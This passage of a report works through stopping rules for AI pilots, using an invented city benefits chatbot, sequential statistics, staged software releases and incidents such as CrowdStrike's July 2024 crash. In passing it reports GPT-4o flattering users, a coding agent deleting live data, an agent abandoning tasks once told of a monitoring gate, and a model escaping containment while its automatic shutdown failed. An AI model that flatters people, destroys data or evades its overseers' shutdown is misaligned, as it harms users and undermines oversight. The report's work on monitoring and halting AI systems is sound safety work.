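Cancer researchers grade each harm instead of only asking whether it is serious. The National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) gives a severity scale for every kind of adverse event it lists. The general wording of the five grades, in the version that the medical encyclopedia Altmeyers reproduces, runs from mild symptoms that need no treatment to death. The city could write a scale of its own:

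| Grade | In medicine | In the city's pilot (invented) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, no treatment needed | A confusing answer that the resident sees through | None, but staff log it |
| 2 | Moderate, minimal treatment needed | A wrong answer that one phone call puts right | Rate |
| 3 | Severe, but no immediate threat to life | A wrong answer that would cost the resident a month's benefit or more | Rate, with a stricter threshold |
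| 4 | Life-threatening, urgent treatment needed | An answer that steers someone in danger away from help | Single event |
| 5 | Death | A death to which an answer may have contributed | Single event |

Grading incidents by severity keeps trivial errors from hiding grave ones. If the city counted all incidents together, 30 confusing answers would look worse than three lost months of rent. A medical scale based on bodily harm doesn't naturally cover a leaked file, so the city has to list it separately.

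### Near misses and repeated faults

A caseworker reads a transcript, sees that the chatbot has given a resident the wrong deadline, and phones them before any harm occurs. Perset and Aranda would call this a hazard, because they reserve "incident" for actual harm. The EU's definition of an incident also excludes it. However, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm.

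A pilot should count near misses, where a caseworker catches the chatbot's mistake before it does harm. Staff watch the system more closely during a pilot than they will afterwards. If the city expands the service and stops reading transcripts, the same answers will cost people money. Grade 3 in the table therefore refers to what an answer *would* cost. This wording also lets a caseworker grade the answer the same day, without waiting to learn what the resident did.

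Other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from such industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the things that designers of a system for AI must decide on. If a near miss can halt the pilot, people who want the pilot to continue have a reason not to mention it. The caseworkers who grade the answers should therefore not work under the project's manager.

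Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In the earlier example, a single outdated web page produced eight wrong refusals. If the city counted causes, a fault that misled 500 residents would be one incident, far below any sensible rate trigger. It should count the people affected when deciding whether to halt, and look at causes when deciding whether to restart. The calculations later in this section assume that incidents occur independently, but eight errors from one page do not, so counting people will cause more false halts than the calculations predict. That seems tolerable when the halt is a short pause, since a page that has misled eight people will soon mislead more.

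### Incidents that nobody reports

A rate trigger works only if someone finds the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though those services had engineers and alarms. A benefits chatbot can fail without setting off any technical alarm, because software that checks only whether the chatbot responded treats a wrong refusal the same as a correct one.

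Complaints would undercount the residents whom the chatbot wrongly turns away. These residents usually have no reason to think it made a mistake, and the people least able to challenge an official answer are often the ones who most need the benefit. If one wronged resident in ten complained, a chatbot that wronged one resident in 500 would appear, judged by complaints alone, to wrong one in 5,000.

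The city can estimate how many errors complaints miss by having caseworkers read a random sample of conversations, as in the Friday check, and compare the errors they find with those residents reported in the same sample. If caseworkers find ten errors and residents reported two of them, complaints catch about a fifth. Ten errors give only a rough estimate, so the city would do better to apply its threshold to the reviewed conversations and treat complaints as extra reasons to investigate.

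### Harms that surface late

Reviewers cannot grade an answer until someone knows whether it was right. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and the discovery of its true outcome the blind period. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer notices. A hospital may wait months or years to find out whether a prediction about a patient was correct.

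While outcomes are still unknown, operators often rely on substitute measures, such as checking whether the system's inputs still resemble earlier ones. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, introducing artificial changes into the data and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of substitute measures detected every case in which the inputs had changed, but none in which the inputs stayed the same and only the correct answers changed. No method that uses only inputs could detect the latter.

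The city could easily face that second case. If the government lowers the income limit in week six, residents will keep asking the same questions in the same words, but some of the chatbot's answers will become wrong. Monitoring the questions would not reveal this, so someone would have to check the answers against the current rules.

When reviewers cannot recognise a harm on the day, the city has to allow for the residents who will be exposed to it before it comes to light. If a pilot handles 10,000 conversations in twelve weeks and a certain kind of error takes four weeks to discover, about 3,300 more conversations will take place before the city can confirm the first case. A chatbot that makes the error once in 500 conversations will harm six or seven more residents in that time. The city can reduce that number by admitting fewer people at first, but a more sophisticated threshold won't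 help, because the city can't apply it until the outcomes are known. When the city calculates the rate of that error, it should also leave out conversations less than four weeks old, which would otherwise look harmless only because nobody has had time to discover the harm.

### Two simple counts

Suppose that caseworkers read the pilot's first 10,000 conversations and count the costly errors, meaning grade 3 answers, each of which would cost a resident at least a month's benefit. The city would tolerate one costly error in 2,000 conversations and considers one in 500 unacceptable. In 10,000 conversations, a chatbot would make an average of five costly errors at the tolerable rate and 20 at the unacceptable rate.

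A rule that halts the pilot at the first costly error would halt even a tolerable chatbot 99.3% of the time, so the city might as well not run the pilot under that rule. The chance that such a chatbot gets through the pilot without a costly error is (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or 0.7%.

A more patient official might halt the pilot at the tenth costly error. A tolerable chatbot makes that many only 3.2% of the time, while an unacceptable one does so 99.5% of the time. This rule separates the two well but slowly, because the unacceptable chatbot takes 5,000 conversations on average to make its tenth costly error. The rule also ignores how quickly the errors occur. The official would wait for five more errors even if the chatbot made five in its first 500 conversations. That would be overwhelming evidence of a fault, because a tolerable chatbot has less than one chance in 100,000 of making that many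 so early.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to accept or reject batches of military supplies without testing more items than necessary. His sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations of the record after every observation. For the city, the test calculates how much more likely the record would be if the chatbot's rate were one in 500 than if it were one in 2,000.

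A costly error is four times as likely under the unacceptable rate, because 1/500 divided by 1/2,000 is 4. A conversation without one is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.998/0.9995, or about 0.9985. After *k* costly errors in *n* conversations, the ratio is

L = 4^k × 0.9985^(n − k)

Each costly error multiplies the ratio by four, and each clean conversation shrinks it by about 0.15%. The city halts when L reaches a limit A, which depends on the two error rates it will accept. Let α be the chance of halting a tolerable chatbot and β the chance of failing to halt an unacceptable one. Every record that ends in a halt is at least A times as likely under the unacceptable rate as under the tolerable one. Adding up all such records, the chance of halting an unacceptable chatbot is at least A times the chance of halting a tolerable one. The city wants the first chance to be 1 − β and the second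 to be α, so it sets

A = (1 − β)/α

With α at 5% and β at 10%, A is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Taking logarithms turns the rule into addition. The city halts when

1.3863 × k − 0.0015019 × (n − k) ≥ 2.8904

Solving for *n* gives the last conversation at which each costly error would trigger a halt:

| Costly error | Halts the pilot if it comes by conversation |
|---|---|
| 1st or 2nd | Never |
| 3rd | 847 |
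| 4th | 1,771 |
| 5th | 2,695 |
| 6th | 3,619 |
| 8th | 5,467 |
| 10th | 7,315 |

Each additional error in the table corresponds to about 924 more conversations. A caseworker could apply the table without doing any statistics.

Wald's test also has a lower limit, β/(1 − α), at which the inspector accepts the batch and stops testing. The city would reach it after 1,499 conversations without a costly error. That makes sense for a crate of ammunition, whose quality is fixed, but a chatbot can get worse, so the city should ignore the lower limit and continue counting. Doing so changes the error rates somewhat. The three rules compare like this over 10,000 conversations:

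| Rule | Halts a tolerable chatbot | Fails to halt an unacceptable one | Average conversations before halting an unacceptable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First costly error | 99.3% | Almost never | 500 |
| Tenth costly error | 3.2% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Wald's upper limit | About 3.4% | About 2% | About 2,600 |

With nearly the same risk of a false halt, Wald's limit stops an unacceptable chatbot about twice as quickly, and about half of such chatbots stop within 1,771 conversations. However, it lets slightly more of them finish the pilot, because a long stretch without errors can offset later ones.

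The calculation assumes that reviewers find every error. If they miss half, a chatbot with an error rate of one in 500 appears to have a rate of one in 1,000, and the rule halts it fewer than 40 times in 100 instead of 98. The rule is just as unlikely to halt a chatbot whose true rate is one in 1,000, even if reviewers find every error. The city has not said whether that rate is acceptable. If it would not want such a chatbot to finish the pilot, it should set a lower unacceptable rate.

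A long good record can also delay a halt when something changes. After 4,000 clean conversations, the chatbot would have to make seven costly errors in the next 543 to trigger a halt. To reduce this delay, the city can keep a separate count since the last update and restart that count's ratio at L = 1 whenever the supplier replaces the model. It would have to accept that each restart adds another chance of halting a tolerable chatbot by mistake.

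### Why grave harms need their own trigger

Two costly errors never halt the pilot under this rule, even in the first two conversations, because 4 × 4 is 16 and the limit is 18. Allowing two errors is reasonable for lost benefit payments, since a tolerable chatbot will usually make several such errors, but it would be absurd for deaths.

When the tolerable rate of an incident is low enough, the same formula halts the pilot after a single event, which is why a single-event trigger suits grave harms. Suppose that the city would tolerate a leaked file once in a million conversations and considers one in 10,000 unacceptable. One leak multiplies the ratio by 100. Even after 10,000 otherwise clean conversations, the ratio would still be about 37, so a single leak at any point in the pilot exceeds the limit of 18. False halts are also rare, because a tolerable system would leak a file in only about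 1% of pilots of this size.

Setting the tolerable rate at zero would give the same trigger, but a deployer should be wary of doing so for every harm that sounds bad. If even the best available system causes some harm at a true rate of one in 2,000, a single-event trigger for that harm will eventually halt every pilot.

### What a clean record proves

Many pilots are too small for these methods, and their organisers report no incidents. By the rule of three, if *n* uses produce no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

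If the incident rate is *p*, the chance of no incidents in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 2.996/*n*, which people round to 3/*n*.

If a pilot has no incidents in 100 uses, its true incident rate may still be close to 3%. A study of AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, had 100 patients. For the city, a 3% rate would mean 300 costly errors in 10,000 conversations, 15 times the number it considers unacceptable. To rule out a rate of one in 500 with 95% confidence, the city needs about 1,500 conversations without a costly error. To rule out a rate above one in 2,000, it needs about 6,000, and a chatbot with a rate of exactly one in 2,000 would get through that many without a costly error only about one time in 20.

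The limit is about 3/*n* after no incidents, 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two. These limits hold for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. They don't hold if someone checks every day and announces the result from the best day, which is the same problem that repeated looks at the data cause in clinical trials.

### Bayesian rules

Researchers running small cancer trials often monitor side effects with a Bayesian rule. Before the trial, they write down what they believe about the rate of side effects. They update that belief with each patient and stop the trial if the rate is probably too high.

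The city could start as if it had already seen one costly error in 2,000 conversations. After *k* costly errors in *n* pilot conversations, it would then estimate the error rate as if it had seen *k* + 1 errors in *n* + 2,000 conversations (a gamma distribution with shape *k* + 1 and rate *n* + 2,000). Suppose it halts the pilot once there is a 95% probability that the true rate is above one in 2,000. The third costly error then halts the pilot if it comes within about 730 conversations, the fourth within 1,940, and the fifth within 3,230. This rule is about as strict as Wald's early on and stricter later.

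An advantage is that the city can explain a halt in terms the public will understand, such as "there is a 95% chance that this chatbot is worse than we said we would accept". However, the 95% threshold does not limit false halts to 5%. A chatbot whose rate was exactly one in 2,000, tested after every conversation, would have about an 8% chance of failing at some point in the pilot. The city has to work out the chance of a false halt separately, by calculation or simulation, before it adopts the rule.

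The starting belief also strongly affects when the rule halts the pilot. If the supplier persuades the city to count its earlier testing as one error in 10,000 conversations, the same rule will not halt the pilot until the ninth costly error, and only if all nine come within the first 850 conversations. A supplier's test results may deserve some weight, but before agreeing to a starting belief, the city should calculate how many residents each version would expose.

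### Evidence that survives constant checking

A bet shows why Wald's ratio is especially useful for pilots. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the chatbot in every conversation. A costly error multiplies the gambler's money by four, and a clean conversation reduces it by about 0.15%. If the true rate of costly errors is one in 2,000 conversations, the bets are exactly fair, and if the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. Because the gambler can't expect to profit in either case, the chance of *ever* turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20.

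Statisticians call this running total an e-process. The city can check it after each conversation, on Fridays, or after a press inquiry, and the risk of ever halting the pilot falsely is still at most 5%. The city can also extend the pilot because the results look interesting, which would invalidate an ordinary alpha-spending plan, and it doesn't need to set the total number of conversations in advance. With a limit of 20 instead of 18, the third costly error halts the pilot if it comes by conversation 777, the fourth by 1,701, and the fifth by 2,625. The guarantee therefore makes each cutoff fewer than a hundred conversations earlier.

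The unacceptable rate in the formula affects only how fast the gambler wins. If the city guesses that rate badly, the rule will take longer to halt a bad chatbot, but it will still halt good ones at most 5% of the time.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the same idea to decide when a developer has tested enough to launch. They want to know the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Their imaginary gambler bets that this probability is lower than some value *u*. Each output multiplies the gambler's money by

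1 + λ(u − x)

where *x* is 1 if the output contains a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. Each output without a new failure makes the gambler a little richer. Once the winnings are large enough, the developer can rule out *u* and anything above it. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points, because the probability they are estimating falls each time testers discover a new kind of failure. In the simplest version, with λ at 1, a constant failure rate and no failures in *n* outputs, the gambler reaches £20 when *u* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three again, except that it now holds at every look.

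On a set of real sessions with AI coding agents, their method gave tighter bounds than the classic estimate for unseen categories, even when they did not correct that estimate for repeated looks. They also extend the method to tests whose tasks differ from those of real users, and to cases where another AI system labels most of the failures and people check only some of them.

Since nobody can list every harm in advance, the city could use the method on test conversations before launch to decide when new kinds of failure have become rare enough to begin the pilot. The guarantee would not cover how severe the remaining kinds are. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a new kind of confusing answer is trivial, but the same chance of a new kind of privacy breach is not. The city would therefore need a separate bound for grave failures, which takes far more testing.

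### Letting costs set the error rates

The 5% and 10% error rates in Wald's test are research conventions. The city should choose its own rates based on the consequences of each mistake and how likely it seemed, before the pilot, that the chatbot would be bad.

Suppose that before launch the city thinks there is one chance in ten that the chatbot's rate is unacceptable, which makes the odds nine to one in its favour. After some conversations, the odds that it is unacceptable are L/9. Halting is the cheaper choice if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a missed harm, exceed the cost of a false halt. So the city should halt when

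L > 9 × (cost of a false halt ÷ cost of a missed harm)

The right-hand side takes the place of Wald's A. If the city keeps β at 10%, each cost ratio therefore implies a value of α:

| A missed harm costs | Limit for L | False-halt rate this implies | Earliest possible halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as a false halt | 18 | 5% | 3rd costly error, by conversation 847 |
| The same | 9 | 10% | 2nd, by conversation 385 |
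| Three times as much | 3 | 30% | 1st, by conversation 192 |
| Ten times as much | 0.9 | 100% | Before launch |

The first row is the rule the city has used so far. By adopting the conventional error rates, the city in effect treated a few days without a chatbot as twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one run to the end. In the last row, L starts at 1, which is already above the threshold of 0.9. If a missed harm is that bad and the chance of a bad chatbot is one in ten, the city should do more testing before it lets any resident use the system.

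The city needs rough figures to choose its row in the table. Suppose an unacceptable chatbot would make about 15 additional costly errors over the pilot compared with a tolerable one. If each error costs a resident £800 in rent, a missed harm costs £12,000. If a false halt would also cost £12,000, in extra telephone staff, the second row applies. If some of those residents would also face eviction, a row further down applies.

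The calculation is crude. It treats each decision as final, but the city can pause, investigate and restart. That makes a false halt less harmful, which is a reason to set a lower limit. The calculation also ignores how much of the pilot remains, although a bad chatbot can do much less damage with 500 conversations left than with 9,500. The one chance in ten is a guess, and the supplier will probably suggest a smaller figure.

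The city pays for the telephone staff, but residents bear the lost rent, so a city that counts only its own spending will set the limit too high.

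## How do staged software releases stop themselves?

Caseworkers could apply the limits in the previous section with pencil and paper, but somebody would still have to read the count and act on it. Software companies have automated both jobs. They give a new version to a few users first, compare it with the old one, and let a program expand or reverse the release.

### Release, compare, expand or reverse

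Suppose the supplier delivers a new version of the chatbot during the city's pilot. The city sends a random 5% of conversations to the new version and leaves the rest with the old one. Engineers call the small group the canary and the rest the control. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guide for engineers, gives the example of a version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. With a 5% canary, those failures amount to 1% of all requests.

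A program then compares the two groups on guardrail measures, which must not get worse whatever the release was meant to improve. For a website, these might be the share of failed requests and the response time. Google advises comparing both groups over the same period, because in a before-and-after comparison the effects of some other change can be mistaken for effects of the new version. The canary also has to be large enough, and run long enough, to receive a normal mix of requests, because a fault that appears only under heavy load won't show when traffic is light.

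If the canary does much worse, the program pauses the release, returns everyone to the old version or alerts an engineer. Otherwise, it gives the new version to more users in steps. The delivery-kitchen company CloudKitchens deliberately has its system roll back soon after a check starts failing but wait longer before expanding a release, according to its paper *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. Trial statisticians follow the same reasoning when they require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

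Many teams also give each new feature a feature flag, a setting that the software checks as it runs. Changing the setting turns the feature off without a new installation. The city could use a flag to stop the chatbot from calculating benefit amounts while still letting it answer questions about opening hours.

Each added check gives a sound release another chance to fail by bad luck. Google recommends perhaps a dozen measures at most, chosen for how closely they track problems that users notice, and warns that operators ignore or disable a system that raises too many false alarms. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

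### Error budgets

A canary tests one release at a time, while an error budget limits failures from all causes over a longer period. If a service promises 99.9% availability, its budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 43.2 minutes over 30 days, according to the availability table in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016). A fault that broke 20% of all requests would use up that budget in 3.6 hours, or in three days if it were confined to a canary serving 5% of traffic.

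Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), a model policy for an imaginary game service at Google, has most of the parts of a stopping rule. With a million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target gives the service a budget of 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds its budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults, until the service meets its target again. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. The policy also lists in advance the causes, such as a company-wide network failure, that excuse a team from switching its effort to reliability, so the team doesn't have to decide under pressure what counts as an excuse.

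The policy stops changes but leaves the service running. That makes sense when changes cause most failures, and Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to them. It would not help with a chatbot that had been giving wrong answers since launch, because blocking changes would leave the fault in place.

Error budgets also work badly when they allow only a few errors. A service that fails 10% less often than its target allows will exceed a budget of 1,000 errors by bad luck less than once in 1,000 periods. The city tolerates five costly errors in 10,000 conversations. A chatbot that makes costly errors 10% less often than that would still make six or more in 10,000 conversations about 30% of the time. For costly errors, the city therefore needs the sequential tests described earlier, but it could keep an error budget for common problems such as failed connections.

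### Tests that allow constant checking

A canary program may compare the two versions every minute, which makes the problem of repeated looks extreme. CloudKitchens uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the measurements from both groups and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. The standard test controls the risk of a false alarm for a single look. A team that runs it continually without correcting for repeated looks will reverse some sound releases, though reversing a routine software update usually does little harm.

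Companies that run online experiments can instead use always-valid tests, whose false-alarm rate holds no matter how often anyone checks the results. The e-process from the previous section is one way to build them. It can also compare two versions directly, without specifying a tolerable rate.

If the new chatbot is no worse than the old one, each costly error has a 5% chance of coming from the canary, since the canary handles 5% of conversations. If the new version makes costly errors four times as often, that chance rises to

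(4 × 0.05) / (4 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 17.4%

The gambler starts with £1 again and this time bets on whether each error will come from the canary or the control. An error in the canary multiplies the money by 17.4/5, or about 3.48, and an error in the control multiplies it by 82.6/95, or about 0.87. The city reverses the release if the money ever reaches £20, which happens at most 5% of the time when the versions are equally good.

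Three canary errors are enough to stop the release if the old version has made no more than five in the same period, and four are enough if it has made no more than 14. If the two versions were equally good, the old one would have made 57 errors, on average, by the time the canary made its third. The comparison cannot reveal a fault that both versions share, so the city still needs a limit on total errors.

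### What a small first stage misses

Suppose that a new version seriously harms one user in 10,000 and the first stage has 20,000 users. The company should expect two cases. The chance of seeing none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%

so the stage misses the harm entirely about 14% of the time. The chance of a halt also depends on how many cases the company requires and how many it finds:

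| Cases needed to halt | Chance of a halt if staff find every case | Chance if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 3 | 32% | 8% |

A company that waits for a third case to confirm the harm will probably expand a harmful release, even if its staff find every case. It needs about 30,000 users in the first stage for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 46,000 for a 99% chance.

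Later stages can catch some of the problems that a small first stage misses. If the next stage adds 100,000 users, the company should expect ten more cases and would almost certainly see at least one. About ten more people would be harmed because the first stage was too small to reveal the problem, but releasing the version to a million users at once would harm about 100.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

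CrowdStrike sells security software that runs at a low level on customers' Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent those computers a configuration file meant to help detect new kinds of attack. The file crashed millions of them, The Hacker News (2024) reported.

The file required the software to check a 21st value, but the software supplied only 20. It therefore tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), testing missed the error because the test cases accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it.

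CrowdStrike released the software itself in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the configuration files, which the company sent out quickly to respond to new threats. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, and the company cited this as one reason for trusting the new one. But none of the four had used the 21st position, so their success was not evidence about it.

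Even a tiny first stage would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because computers crashed soon after loading the file. Detecting the one-in-10,000 harm, by contrast, takes thousands of users.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not restart the ones that had crashed. Ten days later the company reported that about 99% as many of its Windows installations were online as in the week before the update. It has since begun releasing these files in stages, waiting at each stage to collect data before starting the next, and has given customers more control over when they receive them.

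An AI deployer can easily repeat the mistake by staging new models while sending other changes to everyone at once. The city's project team might think of a new sentence in the chatbot's instructions as a small edit, but it could change thousands of answers by the evening. Any change that can alter an answer should go through the canary, including changes to the documents the chatbot uses.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

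Staging did not stop a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, from reaching users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had done well on most of the company's standard tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the test results and user comparison more weight than the expert testers' concerns.

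The measurements were part of the problem. OpenAI compared versions partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had added the same kind of rating as a training signal for this update. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a more sycophantic model could score better with the canary group. Enlarging that group would have made OpenAI more confident in the misleading result without correcting it.

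OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, and free users got the old version back first, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

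A fault that ordinary monitoring can detect is much quicker to reverse. When a faulty code change disrupted some of OpenAI's services that July, the company rolled the change back, and the raised error rates lasted between about 20 and 35 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Software can count failed requests automatically, but staff needed two days of user feedback and other signals to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, and by then everyone had the update.

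OpenAI said afterwards that it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good, and would sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. A pilot's stopping rule can include the testers' judgment. For example, the city could let any two caseworkers who read the canary's answers delay an expansion for a week without proving that anything is wrong. Early use by a small group can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that year, when the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks.

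### Predicting what a stopping rule will do

A deployer may want to know how much harm a stopping rule would prevent before trying it on anyone. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether old records can be used to estimate this. The study looked at AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by running commands, in a closed test environment. A second model gave each proposed command a risk score, and a stopping gate ended the task as soon as a score passed a set limit.

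The method replays the records of an agent that ran with no gate. Suppose a task had four steps, with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the proposed limit was 0.94. The gate would have stopped the agent at the third step, preventing any harm from that step onward but not any harm from the first two.

For the stopping gate, the replay predicted harm in 3.9% of tasks, and live runs produced harm in 3.0%. The difference fell within the preset margin of three percentage points, but that margin was as large as the live rate itself. The test shows that the replay was roughly right, but a deployer that needed to distinguish 3% from 4% would need a stricter test.

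Replay works less well for a gate that refuses a command and lets the agent try something else, because the old records contain no refusals and so cannot show what the agent would do next. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by saving the state of the test environment before each risky step and rerunning the task from there:

| Gate | Harm predicted from records alone | With reruns | Live harm |
|---|---|---|---|
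| Stopping gate | 3.9% | Not needed | 3.0% |
| Retry gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Retry gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The retry gates ran with a stronger agent, so the rows don't show which kind of gate is safer. The researchers had decided to approve a gate only if they could show that harm was no more than 25% and that the agent still completed enough tasks. They could not decide either case from the records alone. With the reruns, they rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, and the live runs led to the same decisions. If they had treated every refusal as a stop, they would have put gate 1's harm at 24.45% and approved it.

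The records also have to show when each harm occurred. This information let the researchers certify that harm under a stopping gate was at most 6.4%, rather than 15.9%, because they could tell whether the gate would have acted in time. The city should record when each wrong answer occurred and where in the conversation it appeared, not just whether the conversation contained one.

Replay assumes that the agent behaves the same way once the gate exists. When the researchers told an agent about the gate, it abandoned 181 of 400 tasks, more than the replay had predicted. People may also adjust: residents who learn that the chatbot hands certain questions to a caseworker may phrase their questions to get one.

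### Harm that a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores the old software, but not the money, data or trust that people have already lost. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its test databases from its live ones only after a coding agent had deleted live data. Rolling back the agent would not have recovered that data.

When a chatbot can only answer questions, the city can often repair the harm from a wrong answer by phoning the residents affected. If the chatbot can also cancel claims or send letters, the city needs a way to hold those actions back. It could delay every cancellation for three days, so that a halt would also stop the cancellations still waiting. For actions that it cannot delay or reverse, the city should require a caseworker's approval, because a canary only limits how many people are harmed before the program reacts.

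Some harm also falls outside the group that uses the new version. If the chatbot confuses residents and they phone the office, the queue grows for everyone, including people in the control group. Both groups then do worse and the difference between them shrinks, so the canary looks safer than it is. Google warns about similar spillover in software, where a bad canary can slow the servers that the control depends on. The city should watch the office's total workload as well as the difference between the groups.

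### How fast, and into what state?

A rule that requires an immediate halt should specify a time limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers the company's research work, while its public services have separate arrangements for taking models offline. Once the system marks a job as stopped, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission at its next request for output and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions temporarily instead of checking them afresh each time, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

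Those 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. Under an OpenAI policy announced in August 2026, staff had 30 minutes to show that an alert was a false alarm before the company halted the job, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September, before one of the company's training pauses, an alert arrived within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

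A deployer should therefore set separate time limits for noticing a fault, deciding to halt and carrying out the halt. With the city's Friday check, the limits are up to a week to notice, a few minutes to decide and an hour to halt, so a faster switch would hardly shorten the total. The city should also rehearse and time the halt before launch, since an untested switch may not work.

If OpenAI's control system itself fails, it blocks the jobs it oversees, which engineers call failing closed. This suits research, where an interrupted job usually loses only time and computing power. A system that sorts emergency calls should instead send callers straight to the staff on standby when it fails, because blocking calls would be dangerous.

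An interruption can also do harm when a system is halfway through a task. Suppose an agent moves a resident to a new benefit by closing the old claim and then opening another. If the halt comes between the two steps, the resident has no claim. The software should ensure that either both steps take effect or neither does. Zhao and colleagues assumed, without testing, that stopping an agent causes no further harm. The city can test this by interrupting practice cases at every step and checking the state of each one.

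A rollback also requires the old service to remain available. The city can return to its telephone line in the second week because the staff are still there. If it moves them to other work in the eighth week to save money, it can still turn the chatbot off, but it can no longer return to the telephone line as planned.

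## What have AI pilots written into their stopping rules?

The city chatbot's stopping rule has all seven parts because it was written as an example. Three real pilots documented enough of their plans to compare with those parts: a diagnostic chatbot in a Boston clinic, a prescription service in Utah and a welfare model in Amsterdam. The Boston and Utah teams wrote careful rules for stopping a single conversation or request, but much vaguer ones for stopping the pilot itself.

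### AMIE: a physician watching every chat

Google's AMIE chatbot interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before a booked urgent care visit, and their clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

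A physician from the hospital watched each chat live on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. Seven physicians shared this work, and their training told them to interrupt in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the chat
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgment
- a request from the patient to stop

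This rule is nearly complete for a single conversation, because one event is enough to trigger it, the checking is continuous, and the physician who has to act is already on the call. After each chat, the physician also spoke with the patient and corrected anything AMIE got wrong, so the patient did not leave with a false belief. No physician had to interrupt any of the 100 completed conversations.

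The four criteria were grounds for ending a conversation, not for stopping the study. If physicians had interrupted five of the first 20 chats, nothing in the published methods would have required the researchers to stop recruiting. The hospital's ethics committee could have intervened, as such committees can with any research they approve, but there is no set threshold for when they must.

The researchers planned one halt. After the first ten patients, they stopped recruiting until hospital staff had read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. This resembles sentinel dosing in drug trials. Because the trigger was a number of patients, the study could pause without anyone having to admit that something had gone wrong. The published account gives no standard that the first ten chats had to meet, and the team resumed recruiting without changing the protocol.

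### What zero interruptions can show

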